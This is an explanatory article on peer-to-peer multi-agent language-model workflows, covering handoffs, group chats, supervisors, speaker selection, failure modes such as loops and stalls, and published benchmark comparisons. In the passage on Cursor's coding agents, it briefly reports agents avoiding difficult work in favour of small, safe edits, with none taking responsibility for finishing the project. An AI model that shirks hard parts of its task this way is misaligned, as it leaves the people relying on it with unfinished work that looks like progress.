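# Peer-to-peer agent workflows: how agents choose who acts next, hand off work and stop

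## Agents that pass control among themselves

A peer-to-peer agent workflow is a program in which several agents, each built on a language model, decide among themselves which one acts next. They follow no preset order and have no permanent manager assigning the work. Customer support is a common example. If a customer asks about a delivery but turns out to want a refund, the delivery agent passes the conversation to the refund agent. The design also suits work that goes back and forth, such as a text that one agent drafts and another reviews.

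These workflows take two main forms. In a group chat, the agents share one conversation, and a separate part of the program picks each speaker. In a handoff workflow, the working agent picks the next agent.

### Agents, tool calls and the basic cycle

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between calls. To hold a conversation, the program around the model keeps a message history, an ordered list of the user's request, the model's replies and the results of any actions, and sends it to the model again at every call.

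An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, with its own instructions and tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the same three components. Two agents in a workflow may well run on the same model. The instructions and tools that a developer gives each agent make one a coder and the other a reviewer.

A tool is a function that the agent can ask the program to run, such as a database query or a set of software tests. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the function and its inputs. The program runs the function and adds the result to the history, which the model reads the next time it is called. In an example from Microsoft, a refund agent outputs a call to `refund_flight` with the flight number 507811. The agent tells the customer that the refund went through only after the program returns a line confirming it.

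When several agents work on one task, the program repeatedly picks an agent, runs it, adds the output to the history and checks whether to stop. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the version of this loop that OpenAI's own software uses. The program calls the current agent's model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the program executes them and repeats the loop. If it contains a handoff, the program switches to the new agent and repeats the loop. If it is a final answer with no tool work left, the program returns it and ends the run.

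A run ends when it meets its termination condition, which may be a submitted answer, an agreed stop phrase or a set number of turns. A stop phrase is less reliable than a turn limit because it works only if the model writes it. A turn limit is a hard bound, meaning that program code enforces it whatever the model outputs. According to the Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run that exceeds its `max_turns` setting stops with an error.

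Frameworks define a turn differently, which matters when somebody sets a limit on turns. Anthropic counts each round trip of tool calls as one turn, so a single agent can use dozens of turns on one complex job. In AG2, another agent framework, the *GroupChat* documentation describes a round as choosing a speaker, letting it speak and sending its message to the others, so a limit of six rounds allows this to happen six times. The second way of counting is more natural for a workflow of several agents, because one turn covers everything an agent does from taking control to giving it up.

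### Two ways to pick the next agent

In a group chat, all agents read and write one shared message history and speak one at a time. A function or model call, known as the selector, picks the next speaker. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) described a manager that repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's response and broadcasts it to the rest. AG2 offers fixed rotation, random choice and asking a human, and developers can also write their own function. By default, it asks a language model, which receives the conversation and a short description of each agent and replies with a name.

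In a handoff, an agent transfers control to another named agent, usually by calling a tool. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, each possible successor is presented to the model as a tool, so a handoff to an agent named Refund Agent appears as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls that tool, the program makes the refund agent the current agent and passes it the conversation. The first agent gets control back only if the refund agent has a handoff back to it and makes that handoff.

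Developers usually restrict which agents may hand off work to which others. The set of permitted transfers is called a transition graph. In Microsoft (2026), the developer declares the agents and the permitted transfers, and the agents decide which transfer to make.

A group chat manager is central code, even when the conversation has no fixed order, so calling the agents "peers" can mislead. Microsoft describes its group chat as a star with an orchestrator in the middle, and lists "Centralized Coordination" as the first difference from handoffs. Every message goes through the orchestrator, which chooses the speakers and applies the termination condition. This is convenient for builders because it gives them one obvious place to put a limit.

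A handoff workflow is less centralised than a group chat. Microsoft describes its own as a mesh of agents connected directly, "without an orchestrator", but some program must still detect the tool call and start the next agent, as OpenAI's loop does. Microsoft says its older handoff software, part of AutoGen, is at its core a group chat in which the most recent handoff message determines the speaker. Handoff workflows and group chats therefore both have software between the agents, and they differ in where the routing decision comes from.

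Neither form is a fixed sequence, in which a developer sets the order in advance (planner, then coder, then reviewer) and the program follows it whatever the agents output. By this definition, a group chat whose selector picks agents in rotation is a fixed sequence with a shared history.

Both forms differ from a supervisor, a central agent that delegates each piece of work and gets control back afterwards. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a supervisor from a handoff by which agent owns the final answer to the user. A supervisor, which OpenAI calls a manager, always owns it, whereas after a handoff the specialist does. Docker's *Handoff Tool* belongs to a framework that supplies both mechanisms. One tool delegates a sub-task and collects the result, and the other leaves the receiving agent to continue with the user directly.

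Some systems mix these patterns. In a stock-research example from Microsoft, a planner hands off in turn to a financial analyst, a news analyst and a writer, each instructed always to hand back to the planner. Every transfer is a handoff, but the planner acts as a supervisor. With a true supervisor, the program returns control when the specialist finishes, while here the return depends on each specialist's model following its instructions. Group chats can also resemble supervision. In another Microsoft example, the selector is a full agent, told to start with the researcher, go on to the writer and finish only after both have contributed. Because the name of the pattern doesn't establish what picks the next agent or where control goes afterwards, anyone judging such a system should check both.

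### Six turns with a planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a user asks for a function that reads a file of orders and returns the total for each customer. A planner, a coder and a reviewer share the work through handoffs. The planner can hand off to the coder, the coder to the reviewer, and the reviewer to either of the others. The reviewer can also end the run by calling its `submit` tool.

| Turn | Agent | What it adds to the history | Routing decision |
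|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | A plan: read the file, group the orders by customer, add them up | Hands off to the coder |
| 2 | Coder | The function, and a test run that passes | Hands off to the reviewer |
| 3 | Reviewer | An objection: the file contains cancelled orders, which the plan does not mention | Hands off to the planner |
| 4 | Planner | A new rule: leave cancelled orders out | Hands off to the coder |
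| 5 | Coder | A corrected function, with a test for a cancelled order | Hands off to the reviewer |
| 6 | Reviewer | Its approval, and a call to `submit` | None: the program detects the submitted answer and stops |

A fixed sequence could not have made the decision at turn 3. A planner-coder-reviewer script would have ended there, with the objection recorded but unresolved. The reviewer also chose the next agent well. If it had handed the work back to the coder, the coder would have had to guess the rule about cancelled orders.

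The same six turns could occur in a group chat, but the reviewer would only post its objection, and the selector would then have to infer that the planner should handle a gap in the plan. AG2 publishes a similar run with a model as selector. A teacher agent asks for a lesson on the solar system, and the selector picks the planner, the reviewer, the planner again and finally the teacher, whose whole message, "DONE!", ends the run. The termination condition tests only for that phrase, so the run could end even though no agent had checked whether the revised plan met the reviewer's three points.

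Small changes to the example produce the typical failures. At turn 6, the reviewer might ask for shorter variable names, then find them unclear once the coder has shortened them and ask for longer ones. This is a loop, meaning repeated turns or handoffs that bring the task no nearer to completion. Returning to an earlier agent does not always create a loop. The coder acts twice in the table, but the second time it has a rule that it lacked before. As a small precaution against loops, the reviewer's instructions in AG2's lesson example allow only one round of reviews per plan.

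Suppose that at turn 2 the coder writes that its code is ready for review but never calls the transfer tool. The reviewer does not get control, and the result is a stall, in which work remains but no agent acts on it. Microsoft's handoff workflow then prompts the user for input and waits. OpenAI's loop treats a reply without tool calls as the final answer, so the run ends and the user receives unreviewed code. This is a premature termination, a run that stops while required work is unfinished. A test that checks only for runs that hang would catch the coder's mistake in Microsoft's framework but miss it in OpenAI's.

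Task drift occurs when the conversation moves away from the original task. For example, at turn 4 the planner might add the rule about cancelled orders and also propose a chart of the totals, which the user never asked for. The coder would then draw the chart, and the reviewer would comment on its colours. Each message is a sensible reply to the one before, and each turn produces something new, so a check for repetition would not detect the drift.

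### From AutoGen and Swarm to the current frameworks

In 2023, Wu and colleagues presented dynamic group chat as one of six applications of AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft Research and several universities. They intended it for cases where agents do better without a strict order of communication. The direct evidence for the pattern was limited to a pilot study of prompts for selecting the next agent, tested on 12 handmade tasks.

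A year later, OpenAI introduced handoffs in Swarm, a small library that accompanied its tutorial *Orchestrating Agents*. OpenAI warned on the front page of *Swarm (experimental, educational)* that the library was not for production use and had no official support. Microsoft then added the pattern to AutoGen, crediting OpenAI and keeping the name, so "Swarm" in older material may refer to either company's software.

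Swarm and AutoGen have both been replaced, so a new project should start with neither. OpenAI replaced Swarm in March 2025 with its Agents SDK (Willison, *OpenAI Agents SDK*), a library for building agents that includes handoffs as a standard feature. In October 2025, Microsoft introduced Agent Framework as the common successor to AutoGen and a second library, Semantic Kernel (Microsoft, 2025).

AutoGen has been in maintenance mode since then, but accounts differ on what that includes. Microsoft promised to keep fixing bugs and issuing security patches, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. According to the notice on the project page of Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the software will get no new features and is left to its community. A team that still runs AutoGen would do well to find out who would fix a security hole in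 it.

Group chat and handoff, the two forms of this design, now have supported versions. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that both were stable in the Python and .NET editions of Agent Framework. AutoGen's original line also continues outside Microsoft as a fork called AG2. Two of AutoGen's creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, administer the fork, according to Atlan's *What Is AutoGen*.

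## Choosing between peers, a supervisor and a single agent

Software for group chats and handoffs is widely available, so the harder decision is whether agents should route their own work at all. The two main alternatives are to put a supervisor in charge of the specialists or to give every tool and instruction to one agent, which leaves nothing to route. None of the three designs performs best in every published comparison, but the comparisons give a fair idea of which tasks suit each one.

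### The case for each design

A single agent keeps the whole job in one message history, so it never has to explain its work to another agent. Agents that share work must compress their findings into messages, which leave out some information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

Peer groups can decide much less accurately than a single agent when information is split among them. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options, for example in a hiring decision, and then voted. The facts that all four agents held favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that should have decided the vote. Groups running on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, chose the right option in about 85% of trials, and groups on the other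 models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

The weakness of a single agent is that every extra tool and instruction takes up space in the model's context and gives the model more options to choose from at each step. A single agent is also impossible if another company supplies one of the specialists.

The usual argument for a supervisor is that it gives people more control. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a survey of medical agents, argues that a central controller keeps results consistent and gives people a clear place to oversee the work and intervene. It describes peers as more flexible, but says they may be less reliable where safety is critical. It also notes that a supervisor can be a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

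The usual arguments for peers are scale and independence. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), another survey, argues that a system without a global coordinator can grow more easily and survive faults better, because each agent routes work using what it knows locally. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more practical reasons in *SemaClaw*. A developer can test each agent alone, and adding one takes only a prompt and some tools. They think handoffs suit short, well-defined chains in which each step's output is all the next agent needs.

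Zhu and colleagues also state the main objection to peers. An agent cannot observe what happens after it hands off, and without a coordinator, no mechanism detects that the whole task has gone wrong. Suppose the planner in the earlier example had misread the request and asked for totals by product instead of by customer. The coder would write good code for the wrong totals, and the reviewer would approve it because it matched the plan. The user would get the wrong function even though every handoff was correct.

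This objection is serious, but appointing a supervisor does not necessarily answer it. A supervisor can misread the request as easily as a planner can, and Zhu and colleagues point out that its mistakes reach every worker before anyone detects them. Program code, or a separate agent that has no part in the routing, can instead check the result against the original request. Zhu and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a model draws up a graph of subtasks and ordinary code then executes it, but they are not neutral because they built their own framework that way.

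The choice therefore depends mainly on which faults each design tends to miss. In *Language model teams as distributed systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) used the theory of networked computers to predict that centralised and decentralised teams would have different vulnerabilities, and found evidence that they do. An experiment with a simulated factory gives an example of a vulnerability in each design.

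### One factory, three designs

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tests all three designs on the same work in a simulated factory. The factory has six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt. One module dispenses plates, two place wooden blocks on them, and the others inspect the product, take it apart for another attempt if it is faulty, or deliver it. A typical order is a plate with up to five blocks of specified types.

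In the supervisor version, the agent that runs the conveyor also directs six specialists, one for each module. It sends a specialist a task and waits for the reply. The peer version has only the six module agents. Each one moves the plate along the belt at its own edge of the hexagon, then messages the agent at the next stop. In the third version, a single agent has every module's tools.

All three ran on Gemma4:31B, a freely downloadable model with about 31 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial models. Before each model call, the program added the factory's current state to the prompt and withheld any tool that was physically unusable at that moment. Agents in an ordinary handoff workflow rarely get this much help.

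The experiment also limited each peer to messaging a permitted subset of the others, which amounts to a restricted transition graph, and gave it instructions on how to coordinate with them. Several peers could run at once, whereas in a strict handoff only one agent has control. Because the route was partly planned, the experiment can't show how peers would perform if any agent could call on any other.

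Each design attempted nine challenges ten times each. The first five were single orders, some with a complication such as an empty magazine or a defective block. The sixth was two orders at once. The last three contained hidden faults that gave the agents no error message. The table also gives the average number of tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for.

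| Challenge | Peers | Supervisor | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: single orders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: two orders at once | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 7: one assembly module stocks only defective blocks | 90% | 20% | 100% |
| 8: one assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 9: one stretch of conveyor reports success but leaves the plate where it was | 50% | 100% | 40% |
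| Mean solve rate | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Mean time | 353 seconds | 279 seconds | 163 seconds |
| Mean tokens | 222,000 | 375,000 | 312,000 |

The averages depend heavily on which faults the researchers included. Peers and the single agent each solved 84 of 90 runs, and the supervisor solved 78. Without challenge 7, the supervisor would have come first, with 76 of 80 runs against 75 for peers and 74 for the single agent. It would also have used the fewest tokens, about 172,000 per run against 206,000 for peers. The individual rows are therefore a better guide to choosing a design than the averages.

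The cost figures also call for caution, because Köhle and colleagues say they averaged over successful runs, yet attribute the supervisor's very high figures on challenge 7 to runs that timed out. They say the peers were slow partly because of the time spent on messages and partly because the agents competed for one graphics card, so peers might lose less time on hosted models. The peers used few tokens because each agent reads only about its own part of the job. At the cloud prices the researchers quote, even the supervisor's worst failures cost only about 26 cents a run.

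### The defective blocks and the stuck plate

In challenge 7, the first assembly module held only defective blocks, while the second held good blocks of the same types. To fill the order, the agents had to infer from repeated failed inspections that they should change modules. The supervisor managed this in only two runs. In the others, it sent work back and forth between the assembly and inspection agents until time ran out. Those runs lasted 1,050 seconds on average and used about two million tokens each.

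The peers solved the same challenge nine times out of ten, and the single agent solved it every time. In one reasoning trace, the single agent wrote, "maybe I should try the other assembly module". Köhle and colleagues do not establish why the supervisor so rarely tried the other module. The supervisor's prompt included fixed rules for routing a plate after inspection, which may have encouraged it to repeat the same response to the same failure. But the single agent's prompt also included a step-by-step workflow, so the rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

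The supervisor had a live view of the whole factory and was responsible for the whole order, but in eight runs out of ten it kept repeating a step that did not work. This weakens the case for using a supervisor to notice when a task goes wrong.

In Challenge 9, by contrast, the supervisor did better than the peers. The command to move a plate clockwise from one edge of the hexagon to the next reported success, but the plate didn't move. The agents had to infer that the belt was broken and send the plate round in the opposite direction. The supervisor did this in all ten runs and the peers in five. Because each peer controlled the belt only at its own edge, several of them had to learn about the fault and act on it to change the route. According to Köhle and colleagues, the diagnosis became diluted as it passed from agent to agent. To fix this, they suggest a shared memory or a channel for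 messages to all agents.

They credit the supervisor's success to its global view of the conveyor. A global view can't be enough, because the single agent also had one and solved only four runs, using over a million tokens on average. They also argue, more convincingly, that the supervisor only had to route and coordinate, while the single agent also had to assemble, inspect and deliver within one long history.

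This result also calls for caution because the supervisor in this factory operated the conveyor, so the fault was in equipment it controlled. In the peer setup, six agents shared control of the broken part. The result may show that a fault is easiest to fix when one agent controls the faulty component, whether or not that agent supervises the others. Köhle and colleagues acknowledge that the central conveyor puts peers at a disadvantage.

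With only ten runs per challenge, the one-run difference between the peers and the single agent on challenge 9 is no evidence that either is better. The supervisor's failure on the defective blocks and its lead over the peers on the conveyor are both large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

### When one specialist can do the whole job

In customer service, by contrast, the conversation has to reach the right specialist, who can then usually finish alone. Fu-Hinthorn (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, tested this for LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents. The test used 100 retail tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems, and ran every agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

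To make the job harder, Fu-Hinthorn added up to six distractor domains, such as a pharmacy, a restaurant and a car service. Each had 19 tools and its own instructions, none of which helped with the retail tasks. The single agent received all the tools and instructions, while the other two designs gave each domain its own agent. In the "swarm", these agents could hand off to one another and reply to the customer directly. In the supervisor version, only the supervisor could reply.

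With one distractor domain, the single agent did slightly better than either team. With two or more, its score dropped sharply. Its token use kept rising as domains were added to its prompt, while both teams' token use stayed flat. Throughout, the swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor and used fewer tokens.

Fu-Hinthorn traces the supervisor's disadvantage to paraphrasing. The supervisor rewrote each specialist's answer for the customer, which used extra tokens and sometimes introduced mistakes. LangChain's original supervisor had done far worse before several changes together improved its score by nearly 50%. These included a tool that forwards a specialist's answer word for word and a filter that hides the supervisor's routing messages from the specialists. A team that already has a supervisor should probably try these changes before replacing it.

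The benchmark is weak evidence for handoffs in general. LangChain has a commercial interest in agent frameworks, and GPT-4o is now an old model. More importantly, no task needed more than one specialist. A perfect run required the program to reach the retail agent and stay there, so the test didn't measure chains of handoffs, where details can get lost and loops can form. The benchmark does support using handoffs to get a customer to the right specialist.

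It also assumes that every agent in the swarm knows about all the others. That is reasonable within one company's software, but an outside supplier's agent may not know about the others, and the company may not want that agent talking to its customers.

### Whether the task needs a team

Comparisons between teams and single agents are often unfair because the team uses more computing. Kim and colleagues, mostly at Google and MIT, gave both the same total computing budget, tools and prompts. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, five designs and six benchmarks, leaving one older model out of two of the benchmarks.

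In their "decentralised" design, all the agents exchange messages over several rounds of debate and then settle on an answer by consensus. No agent hands control to another, so the study is direct evidence about whether discussion among peers helps, but only indirect evidence about whether agents can route work well. The table shows how much better or worse each team scored than a single agent.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent's score | Supervisor | Debating peers |
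|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft | Step-by-step planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the remaining benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, the supervisor did 19.2% worse than a single agent. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

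The type of task made far more difference than the type of team. In every row of the table, the results for supervisor and peers are within about nine percentage points of each other, while the best and worst tasks differ by well over 100. It therefore probably makes sense for a developer to check whether a task needs a team before spending much time choosing between peers and a supervisor.

The execution traces show why tasks differ so much. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory news while others study company filings and the effects on operations. The supervisor then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The supervised team gave the recipe to one agent and an inventory check to another, although the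 lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used budget that could have gone to reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also report how far each design amplifies errors. They use the tokens in execution traces to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. With a single agent set at 1.0, the supervisor design scored 4.4 and the decentralised design, in which peers debate, scored 7.8. Agents that worked separately, with their outputs simply joined together, scored 17.2. Measured by failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the token-based measure had no significant effect of its own on performance.

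The supervisor has a smaller but clearer advantage in their breakdown of error types. Agents failed to use something already established in 8.3% of cases under a supervisor and 11.2% among debating peers. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% and 3.2% of cases respectively. These differences partly support the idea that a central check catches mistakes, but they don't come close to showing that peers are unsafe.

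The study's most practical finding is that adding agents tended to make results worse where a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there was little left to gain and the agents still had to coordinate. There were exceptions on both sides of that threshold. Debating peers improved on a single agent that scored 62.9% on WorkBench, and the supervisor did worse than a single agent that scored only 34.4% on Terminal-Bench. The threshold is therefore better used as a reason to measure first than as a rule. Newer models have also overtaken those in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As models improve, a single agent will pass 45% on more kinds of task, which should leave fewer for which a team is worthwhile.

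Some newer results fit that expectation. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested a strong coding agent on machine-learning engineering. Neither letting it delegate to subagents nor running three peers in parallel significantly improved results, whether or not the peers had a tool for messaging each other. The peers shared one machine, which may have slowed them down.

Other work shows that strong models can still gain a great deal from one another. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without assigned roles share a directory of files while solving unfamiliar puzzles. A communicating team solved as many puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size. In a contest to build the smallest program for recognising handwritten digits, four communicating agents reached 1,957 bytes, while the best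 single-agent result was 3,160. Communication helped when agents had plenty of computing time and a clear measure of progress. Without these, independent agents could do better.

Team structure also affects results with recent models. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 13 percentage points from the same ten agents when the team's structure was matched to the task. On 23 hard mathematics problems, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% with independent agents, 57% with a team of four and 78% with a phased organisation that explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer. None of these experiments tested handoffs. They suggest that a team is worth running when its members explore different approaches or check each other's work, which passing a task along a chain does not guarantee.

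### How large agent teams are organised in practice

The best-documented large teams in 2026 do not rely on handoffs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 Anthropic agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led 999 helpers, splitting up the problem and assigning the parts. All the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

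Work on the first version of that proof, in September, was more decentralised, though a human researcher directed it. Dozens of agents worked from a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement, and any other could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Early attempts without the graph had failed because agents lost track of the project's state. In both versions, software checked every proof, so an agent could not pass off a faulty step as finished. That largely answers the objection about tasks going wrong unnoticed, but most workflows have no equivalent check.

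Cursor, which makes a code editor, first organized its coding agents as peers, then abandoned that design. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how the agents coordinated through a shared file, each claiming a task and locking the file while it made changes. Agents held the locks for too long, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. A better way of handling simultaneous changes removed that bottleneck but exposed a deeper problem. The agents avoided difficult work in favor of small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for finishing the whole project.

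Cursor then separated the roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems and allowed hundreds of workers to build a web browser of over a million lines of code in about a week. This is a company's account of its own development work, without a controlled comparison. It also concerns agents that pick tasks from a list. A handoff workflow would avoid the locks, since only one agent works at a time, but agents could still avoid difficult jobs by passing them on.

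Naming a leader may not be enough. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams received a prompt that made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Others received only a general instruction to form teams and work together. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The model mattered more. Older models left much of their work unmerged, while newer ones merged most of it. Cursor made a bigger change than adding a job title to a prompt, because it changed what each agent could work on.

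Results with several users are similar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested four settings in which people shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did better with one agent serving everybody than with a separate agent for each person. A designated leader with clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For food orders, the effective remedy was a rule that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages.

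Commercial tools also tend to use delegation. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Claude Code gives subtasks to subagents through a tool, and developers often coordinate agents by assigning them fixed roles. The term "agent swarm" can also refer to a system with a supervisor. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) use it for a system in which one main agent creates the others, assigns their work and combines the results. They also found that models are worse at combining results than at dividing or assigning work, so a supervisor that delegates sensibly may still produce a poor final answer.

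### Selection criteria

It makes sense to build the single-agent version first and measure it on a sample of real tasks, because it is the easiest to build and debug and sets the baseline that any team has to beat. If it already succeeds about half the time, or if each step depends closely on the last, the work of Kim and colleagues gives good reason to improve that agent instead of adding others. A fair comparison gives the single agent the same token budget as the team.

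If a single agent falls short, the cause should guide whether to divide it. An agent that picks the wrong tool because it has a hundred to choose from will probably benefit from being split by domain, as in LangChain's test, but one that has the right tools and reasons badly probably won't.

Handoffs fit best when one specialist at a time can do the work from what is already in the conversation and should speak to the user directly. They are a poor fit when fixing a likely fault would require several agents to change course together, as the stuck plate did. If such faults are possible, the agents should have a shared record of the task's state, or one agent should be responsible for the component they all depend on.

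A supervisor is the better choice when the work splits into parts that can run in parallel and the results need combining. It also suits a shared resource that needs a single owner, such as a budget. The supervisor should forward a specialist's answer unchanged when there is nothing to combine. It should also have a limit on repeated attempts, because the factory's supervisor used two million tokens on an approach that was never going to work.

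If the order of work is known in advance, a fixed graph of steps may make all three unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues note that such a graph makes it easy to find the step that failed and to pause for a person's approval. However, it can handle only the situations its designer foresaw.

In any of these designs, something outside the routing should compare the final result with the original request. If a mistake would be serious, a program or a person should do this check, because neither the peers nor the supervisor in the factory reliably caught every fault.

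By these criteria, the delivery agent that passes a customer to the refund agent is a good use of handoffs. Using a planner, coder and reviewer to write a function that totals a file of orders is harder to justify. A current model could write and test that function alone, and the question about cancelled orders should have gone to the user.

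## Selecting the next speaker in a group chat

A developer who uses a group chat must decide what picks each speaker. By default, a language model does this in AG2 and in the version of AutoGen that Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* documents. A language model is the most flexible choice, but it can fail in more ways than the alternatives.

### What a model selector reads

When a model selects the next speaker, the program gives it the conversation and the candidates' names and descriptions. In AG2, an opening message lists the roles and names, the conversation follows, and a closing message repeats the request to choose a speaker. The default opening begins "You are in a role play game", and both messages end with "Only return the role." Microsoft puts the same material in a single prompt with slots for the names, descriptions and history. Its sample prompt also includes an instruction to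 let the planner assign tasks before the other agents start work.

If an agent has no description, AG2 gives the selector that agent's instructions. These are often a poor substitute, because developers write them to explain how the agent should work rather than when it should speak.

The program can narrow the candidates before it asks the model to choose. When the last message is a request to run a function, AG2 by default considers only agents that have that function. A transition graph can narrow the choice further. By default, AG2 lets an agent speak twice in a row, but AutoGen does not. In a Microsoft example, the developer had to allow repeats so that a web search agent could look up three basketball statistics, one search per turn, without another agent speaking between searches.

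Message format can matter as much as content. AG2 labels its closing request as a system message, but Mistral's interface requires the last message to come from the user, so developers using Mistral models must change a setting. In a GitHub thread, *SelectorGroupChat leveraging Ollama model does not select speaker*, a developer found that Llama models returned nothing useful when the history was part of the system instructions, but picked a speaker when the history was sent as a separate user message. A team that changes its selector model should therefore test the selector again, even if the agents stay the same.

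Microsoft advises against long selector prompts. It estimates that a model like GPT-4o can handle one condition for each agent, while a small model such as Phi-4 needs the simplest prompt possible. It also suggests that developers who are writing several conditions per agent consider moving them into code. That still seems right, even though current models can follow longer prompts than either of these, because code applies the conditions the same way every time.

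### When the reply is not a usable name

The selector's reply is ordinary text, so the program has to find a name in it. AG2 counts the agents mentioned in the reply and accepts the reply if there is exactly one. Otherwise it prompts the selector again, in a side conversation with a second agent that checks the answers.

| Selector's reply | What AG2 does |
|---|---|
| Names one agent | Gives that agent the turn |
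| Names several agents | Asks again, with rules for choosing: first the agent the reply speaks as ("As the..."), then the one it calls "next", then the first one named |
| Names nobody | Asks again with the same rules and a list of the accepted names |
| Names an agent that does not exist | Has no separate rule; because the program looks for real agents, this should count as naming nobody |
| Still unusable after two more attempts | Gives the turn to the next agent in the list |

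Names in agent descriptions should match the registered names exactly, because a mismatch can easily lead the selector to name an agent that does not exist. In AG2's lesson-planning example, the reviewer's description mentions "the lesson_planner", which is a variable in the developer's code. The agent's actual name is `planner_agent`. The selector chose correctly in the published run, but a model that copied the name from the description would have returned an invalid one.

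AutoGen also checks that the model has selected exactly one participant, according to Microsoft, but its fallback is different. When the attempts run out, it returns the previous speaker, even if the developer has forbidden repeats, according to extrasmall0 in *fix(agentchat): respect allow_repeated_speaker=False in selector fallback*, a proposed code fix that was still open. An agent that has just finished its part then gets another turn with nothing new to respond to, and it keeps speaking for as long as the selector keeps failing.

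AG2's fallback keeps the conversation going, but it can hide a broken selector. If the selector never returns a usable name, the agents just speak in rotation, and the transcript may look normal. AG2 has a setting, useful during development, that prints each of the selector's replies and whether it succeeded. Microsoft's guide to group chat in Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, gives no retry or fallback rule, so developers using the framework should test what happens when the selector returns an unusable name.

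### A valid name for the wrong agent

Retries catch replies that the program cannot use, but not those that name an existing agent that should not speak next. Vague agent descriptions make that mistake more likely.

Suppose the planner, coder and reviewer from the earlier example work in a group chat, and the reviewer objects, "The file contains cancelled orders, and the totals include them. This problem needs fixing." As before, the gap is in the plan, so the planner should speak next. The selector has the descriptions in the middle column.

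| Agent | Vague description | Rewritten description |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Helps plan the work. | Decides what the function must do. Speaks first, and again whenever the plan does not cover a case. |
| Coder | Writes code and fixes problems. | Writes and corrects the function to match the plan. Does not decide which orders count. |
| Reviewer | Checks the work. | Tests the function against the plan. Speaks after each change to the code. |

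The reviewer has reported a problem, and the coder's description includes fixing problems, so the selector reasonably names the coder. But the coder has no rule for handling cancelled orders, so it might subtract them from the totals when it should leave them out, and then write a test that confirms its guess.

The rewritten descriptions include when each agent should speak as well as what it does. The planner is now clearly responsible for a case missing from the plan, and the coder's description rules out the decision that the coder wrongly made. In Microsoft's basketball example, the planner's description likewise states that the planner should act first on a new task.

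The reviewer's message was also part of the problem. If the reviewer had written that the plan gave no rule for cancelled orders, even the vague descriptions might have been enough. To find out which change helps, a developer can save the conversation up to that message and ask the selector for a name several times with each set of descriptions. Each trial takes only one model call, and no other agent has to run.

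### What a model selector costs

A model selector adds about one model call per turn. In the basketball example, the planner speaks once, the search agent three times, the analyst once and the planner once more. Each of these six turns takes one call to the agent's model and one for the selector to choose the speaker, making twelve calls in all. The printed token counts cover only the agents' six calls, so a cost estimate based on them leaves out the selector's share.

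Failed selections add more calls. AG2 retries a failed selection up to twice by default, so one selection can take three calls. The developer picks the agent that starts, so a chat limited to ten rounds has at most nine selections, which take between nine and 27 calls.

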